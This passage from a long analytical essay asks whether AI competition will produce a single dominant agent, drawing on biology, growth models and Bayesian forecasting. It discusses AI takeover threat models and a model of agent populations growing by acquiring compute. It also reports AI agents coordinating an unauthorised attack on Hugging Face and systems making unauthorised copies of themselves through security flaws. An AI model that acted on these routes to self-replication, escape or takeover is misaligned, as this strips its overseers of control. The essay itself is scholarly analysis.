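Trade is a bigger problem for the argument. Countries that trade extensively grow more like one economy, so trading blocs become the competitors. The United States produces about 25% of the world's output, and the countries producing the other 75% could form a bloc and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He thinks the United States might reach that share. Britain's share rose several-fold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates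 that a comparable shift would take the United States to about 70%. Together with its allies, the United States already produces more than half.

No country makes everything it needs, and cutting off trade would be expensive, especially trade in computer chips. But if trade stopped and every country's output fell to a third of its previous level, a country that had produced more than half of the world's output would still produce more than half.

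Davidson is most convinced by the objection that followers can copy. The leading country has to discover new technologies, while those behind can adopt them, which helped Japan and China catch up in the twentieth century. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying training techniques from American companies. If a company sells access to a model, competitors can train their own models on the model's answers, and they can take apart any chip or robot they buy. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would profit most by selling their systems' advice abroad. In one of Davidson's examples, American AI systems tell German workers how to build robots with German machines, and the robots end up in Germany.

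Adding a term for copying to Davidson's equation shows how fast the copying would have to be. Suppose the follower closes a fraction c of the gap each year, on top of its own growth. The leader's relative advantage shrinks if c exceeds the follower's own growth rate. In the example, closing 5% of the gap a year is enough at first, when the follower grows at 2% on its own, but not once its own growth passes 5%. Copying therefore has to speed up as growth does, and AI might speed up both.

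Most species can't copy a competitor's advantages, though bacteria sometimes pick up useful genes from other lineages, as Desulforudis did. AI developers can copy each other, which makes lasting competition more likely among them than among most organisms. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Its government would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make. He thinks this might happen if a small group seized power, or if the United States and its allies extended their export controls on AI chips.

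Davidson also considers whether a winning bloc would hold together. If 100 people had equal shares of output, 51 could outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 could outgrow the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a national government could stop half of its country from breaking away. The second reply assumes that the country is already unified. Hyperbolic growth could increase a unified agent's share of output, but it wouldn't unify separate agents.

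A larger share doesn't necessarily give the leader control over its rivals, either. In a 2026 model that Langley published without peer review, the ratio of the leader's capability to a rival's can grow without limit, but that alone doesn't mean the leader could direct or disarm the rival. For example, a country with a hundredth of the leader's output could still have nuclear weapons. Langley also looked for accelerating growth in six measures and didn't find it.

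### Would copies act as one?

A dominant meerkat can't be in two places at once, and a human ruler depends on officials and guards who have interests of their own. A mind that could copy itself might avoid both problems. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) discusses emulations, which are computer models that would behave like particular human brains. He argues that competition would favour superorganisms, which he defines as groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

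Such a group could get more work out of the same computers. It could save an emulation's state when it was rested and concentrating well, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might make emulations several times more productive on tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also try different teaching methods on thousands of copies, build the next generation from the best and delete the rest. Emulations that cared mainly about their own survival would resist being deleted.

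Shulman expects that in a competitive market, people will keep copying emulations until wages fall to the cost of renting a computer. A superorganism with even a modest productivity advantage could then outbid self-interested emulations for hardware, and those emulations could no longer afford to run.

Deletion would also keep the members loyal. Copies start with the same values but might drift apart as they have different experiences. If a fresh copy of the saved state replaces each one after a short time, they can't drift far. Animals get similar protection by growing from a single cell, but only once a generation, while emulations could return to a saved state every hour.

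Shulman describes two ways this could lead to a singleton. One superorganism could staff a country's whole army, police force and bureaucracy, with a copy to watch every other resident if necessary. Or several superorganisms could make a treaty and enforce it with joint inspection teams containing copies of each. The inspectors would regularly return to their saved states so that they couldn't retain any country's military secrets. This second route wouldn't require anyone to defeat the others, and no animal or plant can offer its rivals such guarantees.

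The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that maintaining shared values takes resources and doesn't guarantee good coordination. He observed that in both evolution and human organisations, values match closely on small scales and much less on large ones. The parts of one brain share more values than the members of a species do, and a firm's staff share more than a nation's citizens. Even a group with identical values may coordinate badly. The Argentine ants of southern Europe, for example, tolerate one another along thousands of kilometres of coast without acting together.

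Hanson's other main objection is that copies need to specialise. Copies that do different jobs adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they learn into one mind. A group that keeps restarting from one saved state loses these improvements, and its all-purpose version may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the benefits of cooperation more cheaply. An emulation could agree, before its creation, to stop running when it could no longer pay its costs. He accepts that groups of copies might be somewhat larger than today's organisations, but sees no reason why one group would cover the world.

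Part of Shulman's proposal is easy to carry out with current AI models. Thousands of running copies can use the same weights (the numbers a model acquires in training), and every conversation can start from the same state. Hanson's objection becomes stronger when copies keep separate memories or are trained separately, which may make them more useful but also less alike.

It is not obvious which part of an AI system should count as the individual. *The Pando Problem* (Kulveit, 2025) compares AI systems with Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks in Utah that grow from one root system. Pando can count as one tree or many. An AI individual could similarly be a single conversation, everything that runs on one set of weights, a family of models with the same name, or a character such as Claude. The same weights can support both a helpful character and a devious one.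 Developers could probably also recreate a character on different weights by training them on enough examples of the character's behaviour.

Whether copies of an AI model cooperate may depend on how developers reward them. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* gives the example of two GPT conversations that work on different parts of a maths problem and are rewarded only if their combined answer is right. This trains them to help each other. A developer could also reward Claude and GPT jointly, although they have different weights. Copies of one model that receive separate rewards have no such direct incentive to help each other.

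AI models with identical weights resemble close relatives, and models that share a reward resemble a mitochondrion and its host, which share a fate. Relatedness wasn't enough to make workers of the Cape honeybee clone cooperate, because selection favours each worker's own reproduction. Copies of an AI model could also fail to cooperate if developers or markets kept whichever copies did best individually.

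However, AI systems might cooperate in a way that bees can't. Kulveit points out that if a system expects others like it to act in a certain way, that expectation is evidence about what it will do. Under some decision theories, that is a reason to act the same way. Similar systems might therefore coordinate without communicating, even if different companies built them.

Experiments provide more evidence about teamwork than about loyalty. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) cites a study by Zhan and colleagues in which groups of up to 1,024 agents tried to reproduce software. The success rate rose with the logarithm of the number of agents, so each doubling added about the same amount. The paper also cites a study in which teams of agents exploited software vulnerabilities better than a single agent did. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team has studied how groups of agents fail, including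 through sabotage and lapses in cooperation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents coordinated an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, though METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that only about 700 of some 1,200 took part. Agents can clearly combine their work, but they may do so because they share a task, without any lasting loyalty between copies.

### A minimum population

A group of agents may be able to do things that a few of them can't. Crawley and Tanaka model what would happen if a population of AI agents tried to obtain computing resources and use them to run more agents. They write its growth as

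τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ].

A population of N agents makes joint attempts to add more agents. An attempt lasts τ on average and succeeds with probability p(N). A success adds an average of κ new agents for each existing one, and a fraction μ of the agents is lost during the attempt, for example because someone shuts them down. The population grows when κp(N) is greater than μ. If κ is 1 and μ is 0.2, more than 20% of attempts have to succeed.

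If the agents work separately, each one's chance of success is the same however many there are, so size makes no difference to whether the population grows. If they pool their work, a larger population is more likely to succeed. Crawley and Tanaka treat each attempt as a search through branching possibilities, in which every further step multiplies the number of paths to check. From this and some simplifying assumptions they get

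p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β),

where p₀ is the success rate of a tested group of N₀ agents, and β measures how much collaboration helps. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the minimum population for growth:

N₀[(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β).

In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, growth requires a success rate of 20%, and β is 0.035. Doubling the group reduces its failure rate by only 2.4%. But a population of more than about 463 would grow, while a group of 16 would shrink. A laboratory that tested only 16 agents could wrongly conclude that the model was safe in any number.

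Ecologists call this kind of threshold a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in groups than alone. The threshold depends heavily on β. Doubling β to 0.07 would lower it in the example from 463 to about 86. Crawley and Tanaka say researchers would have to measure β for real systems.

A minimum population favours large, established groups over newcomers, as hyperbolic growth does. But this advantage shrinks as groups get larger, because a success rate can't rise above 100%. A group far above the minimum grows roughly exponentially. Two large groups with the same κ and μ could therefore both keep growing, without the larger one steadily increasing its share relative to the other.

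The model leaves out most of what would decide a contest between groups. It has no rival population, and it assumes that computers and other resources never become scarce. It also assumes that agents can share work without delays and that large groups are no easier to detect than small ones. If detection became easier as a population grew, μ would rise and growth could stop.

Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and don't claim that any current population is near its threshold. They are concerned because OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem but has published results on cybersecurity-related tasks only for groups of up to 16. They recommend increasing group size gradually in controlled tests and re-estimating the threshold for each new generation of models.

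### Wild or domesticated?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection will shape AI systems and make the most influential ones selfish, meaning they will pursue their own interests with little regard for people.

Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between countries to cause this. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent has more options and will usually do better, so other companies will copy it. He also expects companies that check every decision to fall behind those that trust their agents, so people will gradually give up control. Once AI systems develop their successors, many generations could pass within minutes. He thinks a few careful developers couldn't prevent this, because less careful ones would outcompete them.

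In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich agree that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. They object that these conditions don't specify who does the selecting. Dog breeding meets them too, and breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. People still decide which AI systems to build, release and copy, so Boudry and Friederich think domestication is a better comparison than evolution in the wild.

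Boudry and Friederich also deny that competition always makes technology more dangerous. Airlines compete, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce standards. But they acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate, because it has far more uses than an aircraft and its designers understand less about how it works than aircraft designers do about their planes.

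Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, either. Some breeders want aggressive dogs, and an army may want lethal AI systems. An AI system might also work out how people were selecting it and pretend to be obedient. Boudry and Friederich reply that the system would already have to be selfish to do this, so the pretence can't explain how selection made it selfish. This is a reasonable answer to Hendrycks's evolutionary argument, but it provides little reassurance about deception, which could have other causes.

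The two sides mainly disagree about whether people will keep control over copying. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources over many generations, Boudry and Friederich would also expect selfish and dangerous systems. They call this AI "going feral", and it could begin in the way Hendrycks describes, with companies gradually giving up oversight. Boudry and Friederich have the better description of AI development so far, but it depends on people continuing to supervise AI systems even when supervision costs them money.

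Neither kind of selection leads directly to a single dominant agent. Feral AI systems would compete with one another, and selection within any group would tend to undermine its unity, as it does in cancer. Domesticated systems could become extremely common without becoming dominant, as cattle have. The candidate for dominance would then be whoever controlled their reproduction, such as a company or a government.

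### Rivals that plan

Few organisms can prepare for a competitor that doesn't exist yet. A honeybee queen kills rival queens in their cells, and a dominant meerkat evicts a subordinate female whose weight is approaching her own. These rivals are already in the nest or group, and the animals' ancestors faced the same kinds of rivals for many generations. Neither animal can foresee a new kind of rival and prevent it from developing. Humans are the main exception. For decades, some governments have tried to stop other countries from building nuclear weapons.

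Several forces that keep ecosystems diverse depend on organisms' lack of foresight. In Lenski's flasks, the L strain keeps excreting the acetate that the S strain lives on. Cyanobacteria couldn't hold back the oxygen that made new ways of life possible. An agent that understood its situation could withhold what its rivals needed, or find and eliminate them while they were still rare.

An organism that defeated all its competitors would no longer be under the selection that had kept it unified, but an AI system with foresight could inspect its copies and deliberately correct them. Boudry and Friederich similarly expect highly intelligent AI systems to direct their own evolution rather than leave it to blind selection.

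But rivals can plan too, as Ju/'hoansi hunters do when they belittle a successful man's catch before he can seize power. Countries that expected one of them to outgrow the rest could form a larger trading bloc, share technology or threaten war while they were still strong enough. An early lead could therefore become permanent more easily than in nature, but it could also unite the other competitors sooner.

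Foresight probably matters more than the other differences, because their effects largely depend on it. A leading country is unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world unless its government deliberately stops its technology from spreading. Copies of a model that learn separately will probably develop different aims unless someone resets or retrains them. Whether AI evolves more like a domestic animal or a wild one depends partly on how well people anticipate the consequences of giving up control.

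### The lead today

AI developers still overtake one another often. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a Capabilities Index. Its pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) report that the top score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. All four are OpenAI models, but different companies lead other rankings. On Artificial Analysis's index, GPT-6 Astra tied for first with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on 7 September 2026, at 53 points. By 29 September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58.

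Open models, whose weights anyone can download, show that followers can still get fairly close to the best models, as one would expect from Davidson's argument about copying. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) covers one of the strongest, MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Xiaomi says it scores 46.3 on Artificial Analysis's index, about 12 points below Claude Opus 5.5.

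Today's rivalry among AI companies is weak evidence about what later AI systems would do. These companies are run by people, and they sell access to their best models, which helps others catch up. A developer that kept its best system to itself, or a system that could act without its developer, would face different conditions.

The present rivalry would also look much the same if hyperbolic growth were just beginning. The top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by a fairly steady 14 points a year since September 2024, with no sign of acceleration, though equal steps on the index may not represent equal gains in ability. In the example based on Davidson's equation, the leader's share rises only from 60% to 63% in the first ten years. Someone watching the two countries during that decade would have little reason to expect one of them to produce 98% of the world's output 23 years later.

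## How much should the biological record change a forecast?

Using biology to forecast whether AI will end with one dominant agent is arguing by analogy. An analogy is good evidence only if the two cases share the features that cause the outcome.

### Which similarities count?

The philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed counting similarities, so that two things that agree in nine of ten known properties would have a 0.9 probability of agreeing in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) points out that there is no agreed way to count properties, and that people who argue from an analogy choose which ones to list. Some similarities are also irrelevant. "Has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules for swans as "is congruent with" does for lines, but the fact that swans of one colour often gather in groups is no reason to expect congruent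 lines to do so.

In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse set three requirements for a good scientific analogy. The two cases must share observable features, those features must be causally connected to the outcome in the familiar case, and the new case must not be known to lack anything essential to that connection. These requirements are a little too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled laboratory electricity and correctly predicted from them that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, though he knew of no cause linking those similarities to the attraction.

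Paul Bartha's 2010 version requires an analogy to meet two conditions. The familiar case must show a clear connection between the shared features and the outcome, and the new case must have no critical difference that would break that connection.

Lenski's experiment meets Bartha's first condition, because biologists know that the S strain persists by feeding on acetate that the L strain excretes. It may not meet the second, because an AI company, unlike L, can withhold what its rivals need. The experiment therefore supports a forecast of coexistence only where the leading company can't withhold what its rivals need, or doesn't want to.

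A closer resemblance can weaken an argument. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that Mars might have life too. This argument is stronger for the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago than for Mars today, even though Mars today is more like Antarctica, because cold makes life harder. Similarly, programs on a computer network can reach distant rivals quickly, so they may be more like bacteria in a shaken flask than bacteria on a plate. In the flask, only one of the three rock-paper-scissors strains remained detectable.

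Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that language models, unlike organisms, have no motive to compete for resources or dominate anyone. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself or it dies, so natural selection has given it a drive to survive and acquire resources. Language models don't maintain themselves, and their goals come from users' prompts. If so, the competitors would be the people and companies that use AI.

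His account of organisms is well supported, but it doesn't follow that a system without a drive to survive won't compete. An AI agent may need more computers to carry out a task, whoever set the task. Heylighen replies that no real system could work out every possible consequence of its actions, but people acquire useful resources without doing that. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies.

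### Species or transitions?

Forecasters often start with how frequently something happened in similar cases. But any event belongs to many classes of similar cases, which can have very different frequencies. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. For example, a driver might be twenty years old and never have had an accident, and an insurer would estimate a different risk from each fact.

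A forecaster could compare AI systems to species in ecosystems, where many competitors usually persist. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, notes that bacteria survived the arrival of plants and animals, and that some began living in animals' guts. It raises the hope that humans might keep a niche in the same way, but warns that an AI-run country that spent little on its people could overtake one that looked after them.

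The other class consists of units in major transitions, where former competitors become parts of a larger whole. This class is very small; Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight such transitions in nearly four billion years.

Researchers who compare AI to these transitions disagree about what to expect:

- Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, expect AI to be "plural, social", provided that it follows the path of earlier transitions.
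- Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned in an earlier paper on "evolvable AI" that a new transition might be coming. In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry said that AI might "replace or at least dominate humans".
- Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest that humans and AI could merge into one evolutionary individual, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025). They compare this to the merger that produced complex cells.

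The forecast depends heavily on which outcome is being predicted. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of the chance of an outcome as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of times it has happened in n cases. None of the eight transitions left one agent in control of all the others, so the rule gives a 10% chance that the next one will. If all eight united formerly independent units, the rule gives a 90% chance that the next one will do that too. The estimates can differ this much because a transition unites parts into new wholes, but many of those wholes still compete with each other.

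The 90% figure is misleading because uniting independent units is part of the definition of a transition. Failed mergers are excluded, so the figure doesn't measure how often competitors merge. The 10% figure is fairer but not very informative, because Laplace's rule gives 50% when there are no cases, and eight cases are too few to fully outweigh that starting assumption.

It makes more sense to choose a reference class by the causes at work. Copies of one model that share a reward and regularly return to the same saved state resemble the cells of a body. Systems built by rival companies are more like species. Both classes could apply at once, with each company's system unified internally but competing with the others.

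Müller and colleagues also argue that people should prepare for the worst outcome experts consider possible, because society might collapse. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't make that outcome more likely. Their more direct argument is that even AI systems bred under human control could be dangerous, because tests of their behaviour can miss rare failures. This argument supports the possibility of a disaster, but not of one AI system controlling the rest.

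### An example with illustrative numbers

Bayes' theorem gives a way to calculate how much evidence should change a forecast. For two competing claims, it can be written as

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under claim A ÷ probability of the evidence under claim B).

Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to claim A, that competition usually leaves many independent agents, and claim B, that it usually leaves one controller. Suppose also that the biological record, with its many competitors and no clear singleton, has a 90% probability under A and a 10% probability under B. The record is then nine times as likely under A, so the odds become 9:1 in favor of A, or a 90% probability. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

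The starting odds have to exclude the biological evidence. If a forecaster chose even odds after thinking about forests and lakes, applying the 9:1 ratio would count that evidence twice. It would also be a mistake to treat lakes, forests and ant colonies as independent evidence and multiply three 9:1 ratios to get 729:1. The competitors in all three lack foresight, which may explain much of what they have in common.

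Most people who expect AI to produce a single dominant agent believe only a narrower claim than B, that one could emerge under special conditions, such as hyperbolic growth combined with exact copying. Biologists know of hardly any populations that meet both conditions, so a diverse biosphere is almost as likely if the narrower claim is true as if it is false. If those probabilities are 85% and 90%, observing a diverse biosphere shifts even odds on the claim to only about 51:49 against.

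The forecaster then has to estimate how likely AI is to meet those conditions. Call this probability q. If the chance of a single controller is 50% under the special conditions and 5% otherwise, the overall chance is

0.5q + 0.05(1 − q).

This comes to 18.5% if q is 30%, and 41% if q is 80%. Biology can justify a low figure for ordinary competition, but it gives little help in estimating q, which depends on how AI systems will grow and who will control their copying.

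### Could we have observed a takeover?

If a single agent had taken over the early biosphere and suppressed anything that might challenge it, humans might never have evolved. We might therefore find ourselves on a planet with many competitors even if most planets with life had been taken over. This is an observation selection effect, in which the conditions that let someone observe evidence also affect what the evidence looks like.

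The effect can be large. In a hypothetical set of 100 planets with life, every planet that escapes a takeover produces observers, but only a tenth of those taken over do.

| | Takeovers are rare | Takeovers are common |
|---|---|---|
| Planets that escape a takeover | 90 | 10 |
| Planets taken over | 10 | 90 |
| Planets taken over that still produce observers | 1 | 9 |
| Share of planets with observers that escaped | 99% | 53% |

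Without the selection effect, our planet's escape from a takeover would favour the hypothesis that takeovers are rare by 9:1. Comparing only planets with observers reduces the ratio to about 1.9:1. If planets that had been taken over could never produce observers, the ratio would be 1:1, and we could learn nothing from the history of the whole planet about how common takeovers are.

Philosophers disagree about whether our existence should also count as evidence. If it does, it is evidence that takeovers are rare, because more planets would then have observers like us. In this example, that would restore the full 9:1 ratio. The weight of the global record therefore depends partly on this unsettled question in probability theory, and on whether an early takeover would have prevented us from existing.

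Evidence from lakes, islands and flasks doesn't have this problem. Biologists would exist whether one lineage or two survived in a flask, and they can see local takeovers. After the Second World War, for example, people accidentally brought the brown tree snake to Guam, where it wiped out most of the native forest birds. The many places where competitors coexist are therefore evidence about competition on that scale, but they are weak evidence about an agent that could plan and act across a whole planet.

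### Will human societies keep getting larger?

Bostrom bases his forecast partly on human history, in which people have gone from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and now international organisations. He argues that this trend, if it continues, points to a singleton. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro made a similar argument in 1978, comparing the expansion of states to competitive exclusion. He estimated that the world had hundreds of thousands of independent political units about 3,000 years ago, compared with fewer than 200 states when he was writing.

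Good evidence shows that political units have grown larger over the long term, though not steadily. The United Nations began with 51 members in 1945 and now has 193, mainly because European empires broke up. Regional alliances have grown over the same period, but their members usually keep their own armies.

A forecast of a single world government assumes that societies will keep merging until only one is left. Many societies united to defend themselves against a neighbour, but a world government would have no neighbour. Past mergers are therefore weaker evidence about a final merger of a few large powers into a single authority.

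Bostrom suggests other ways to take that last step. A catastrophe could convince governments that they need a common authority, as the world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. Or one group could get far enough ahead in AI to stop everyone else from catching up. Both are possible, but the League and the United Nations never had the power to disarm their strongest members, and the trend in the size of societies doesn't show how likely a decisive lead in AI is. Bostrom also acknowledges that some technologies, such as cryptography, could make centralised control harder.

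### Would a singleton fall apart?

*God Hates Singletons* (2023), an essay in the magazine Palladium, reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that minds and governments hold together only while they face outside resistance, so an agent that defeated all its rivals would split into factions. Even parts with the same ultimate values could come into conflict over resources, as branches of an army and government departments do. Robin Hanson has similarly argued that shared values don't guarantee coordination.

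Biology gives this argument some support, because competition between bodies, and between ant colonies, helps keep each one united. But the essay assumes that an AI system couldn't stay united by inspecting and correcting its own copies once it had no competitors.

It also sets too high a standard. No government is completely unified, but many have prevented their departments from breaking away. A singleton could tolerate much internal disagreement as long as it could stop any faction from replacing it. It wouldn't have to last forever either, so showing that every large agent eventually falls apart would not rule one out.

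The essay's other argument is mathematical, and cites several theorems about the limits of formal reasoning. One is Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system can't prove in general that everything it proves is true. An AI system that changed itself only after proving the change safe might therefore be unable to trust a new version that reasoned the same way. The essay also cites the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's long, unsuccessful search for a design that would provably keep its values.

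These theorems limit what a system can prove, but they don't show that it will behave unreliably. They also don't rule out all cooperation based on proof, although the essay suggests that they would prevent AI agents from reading one another's code and proving that they will cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2014 paper by Mihály Bárász and colleagues, showed that this kind of cooperation can work in a simple game. It described a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, and used Löb's theorem itself to show that two copies would cooperate. This is far from a design for a stable singleton, but the essay doesn't prove that such a design is impossible.

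### Does better thinking need many agents?

Evans and colleagues argue that intelligence is social, so more powerful AI will come from many interacting minds. Part of their evidence is that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, appear to simulate debates between different points of view as they work through a problem. This conversational style becomes more common when developers reward models only for correct answers. Strengthening it improved accuracy, which suggests that the debates help the models reason.

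However, these debates take place inside a single model, and one company can control them all. The historical part of the argument has the same problem. Evans and colleagues describe a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their effect on the wider economy. The state could do more than the scribe, but a ruler could still control it. There is fairly good evidence that groups can think better than individuals, but it doesn't show that power will remain divided.

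*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) argues that diverse teams of AI agents will make more discoveries than a single superintelligent agent. It relies partly on a 2004 theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which shows that a diverse group can outperform a group of the best individual problem-solvers under certain conditions. Some members of a diverse group can also keep working on an unpopular idea. For decades, most researchers blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid, but a few continued to study bacteria, which turned out to be a major cause.

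This is a good reason to build diverse teams, but one company could own every agent in a team. Singer and Garzino Demo also say that the industry now concentrates on building single, very powerful models. They are therefore partly recommending that developers change course, and developers might not do so.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) uses a model to examine whether humans and AI could persist together. In the model, AI systems built on the same technology may fail together, and people may then choose to restore the ones that have helped them. Selection can therefore favour helpful systems even if helping people reduces how much those systems reproduce in the short term. This requires people to recognise which systems helped them, and AI to keep depending on human support. If AI can grow without people, the human population in the model can grow or decline, and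 feedback between the two populations can reinforce either trend.
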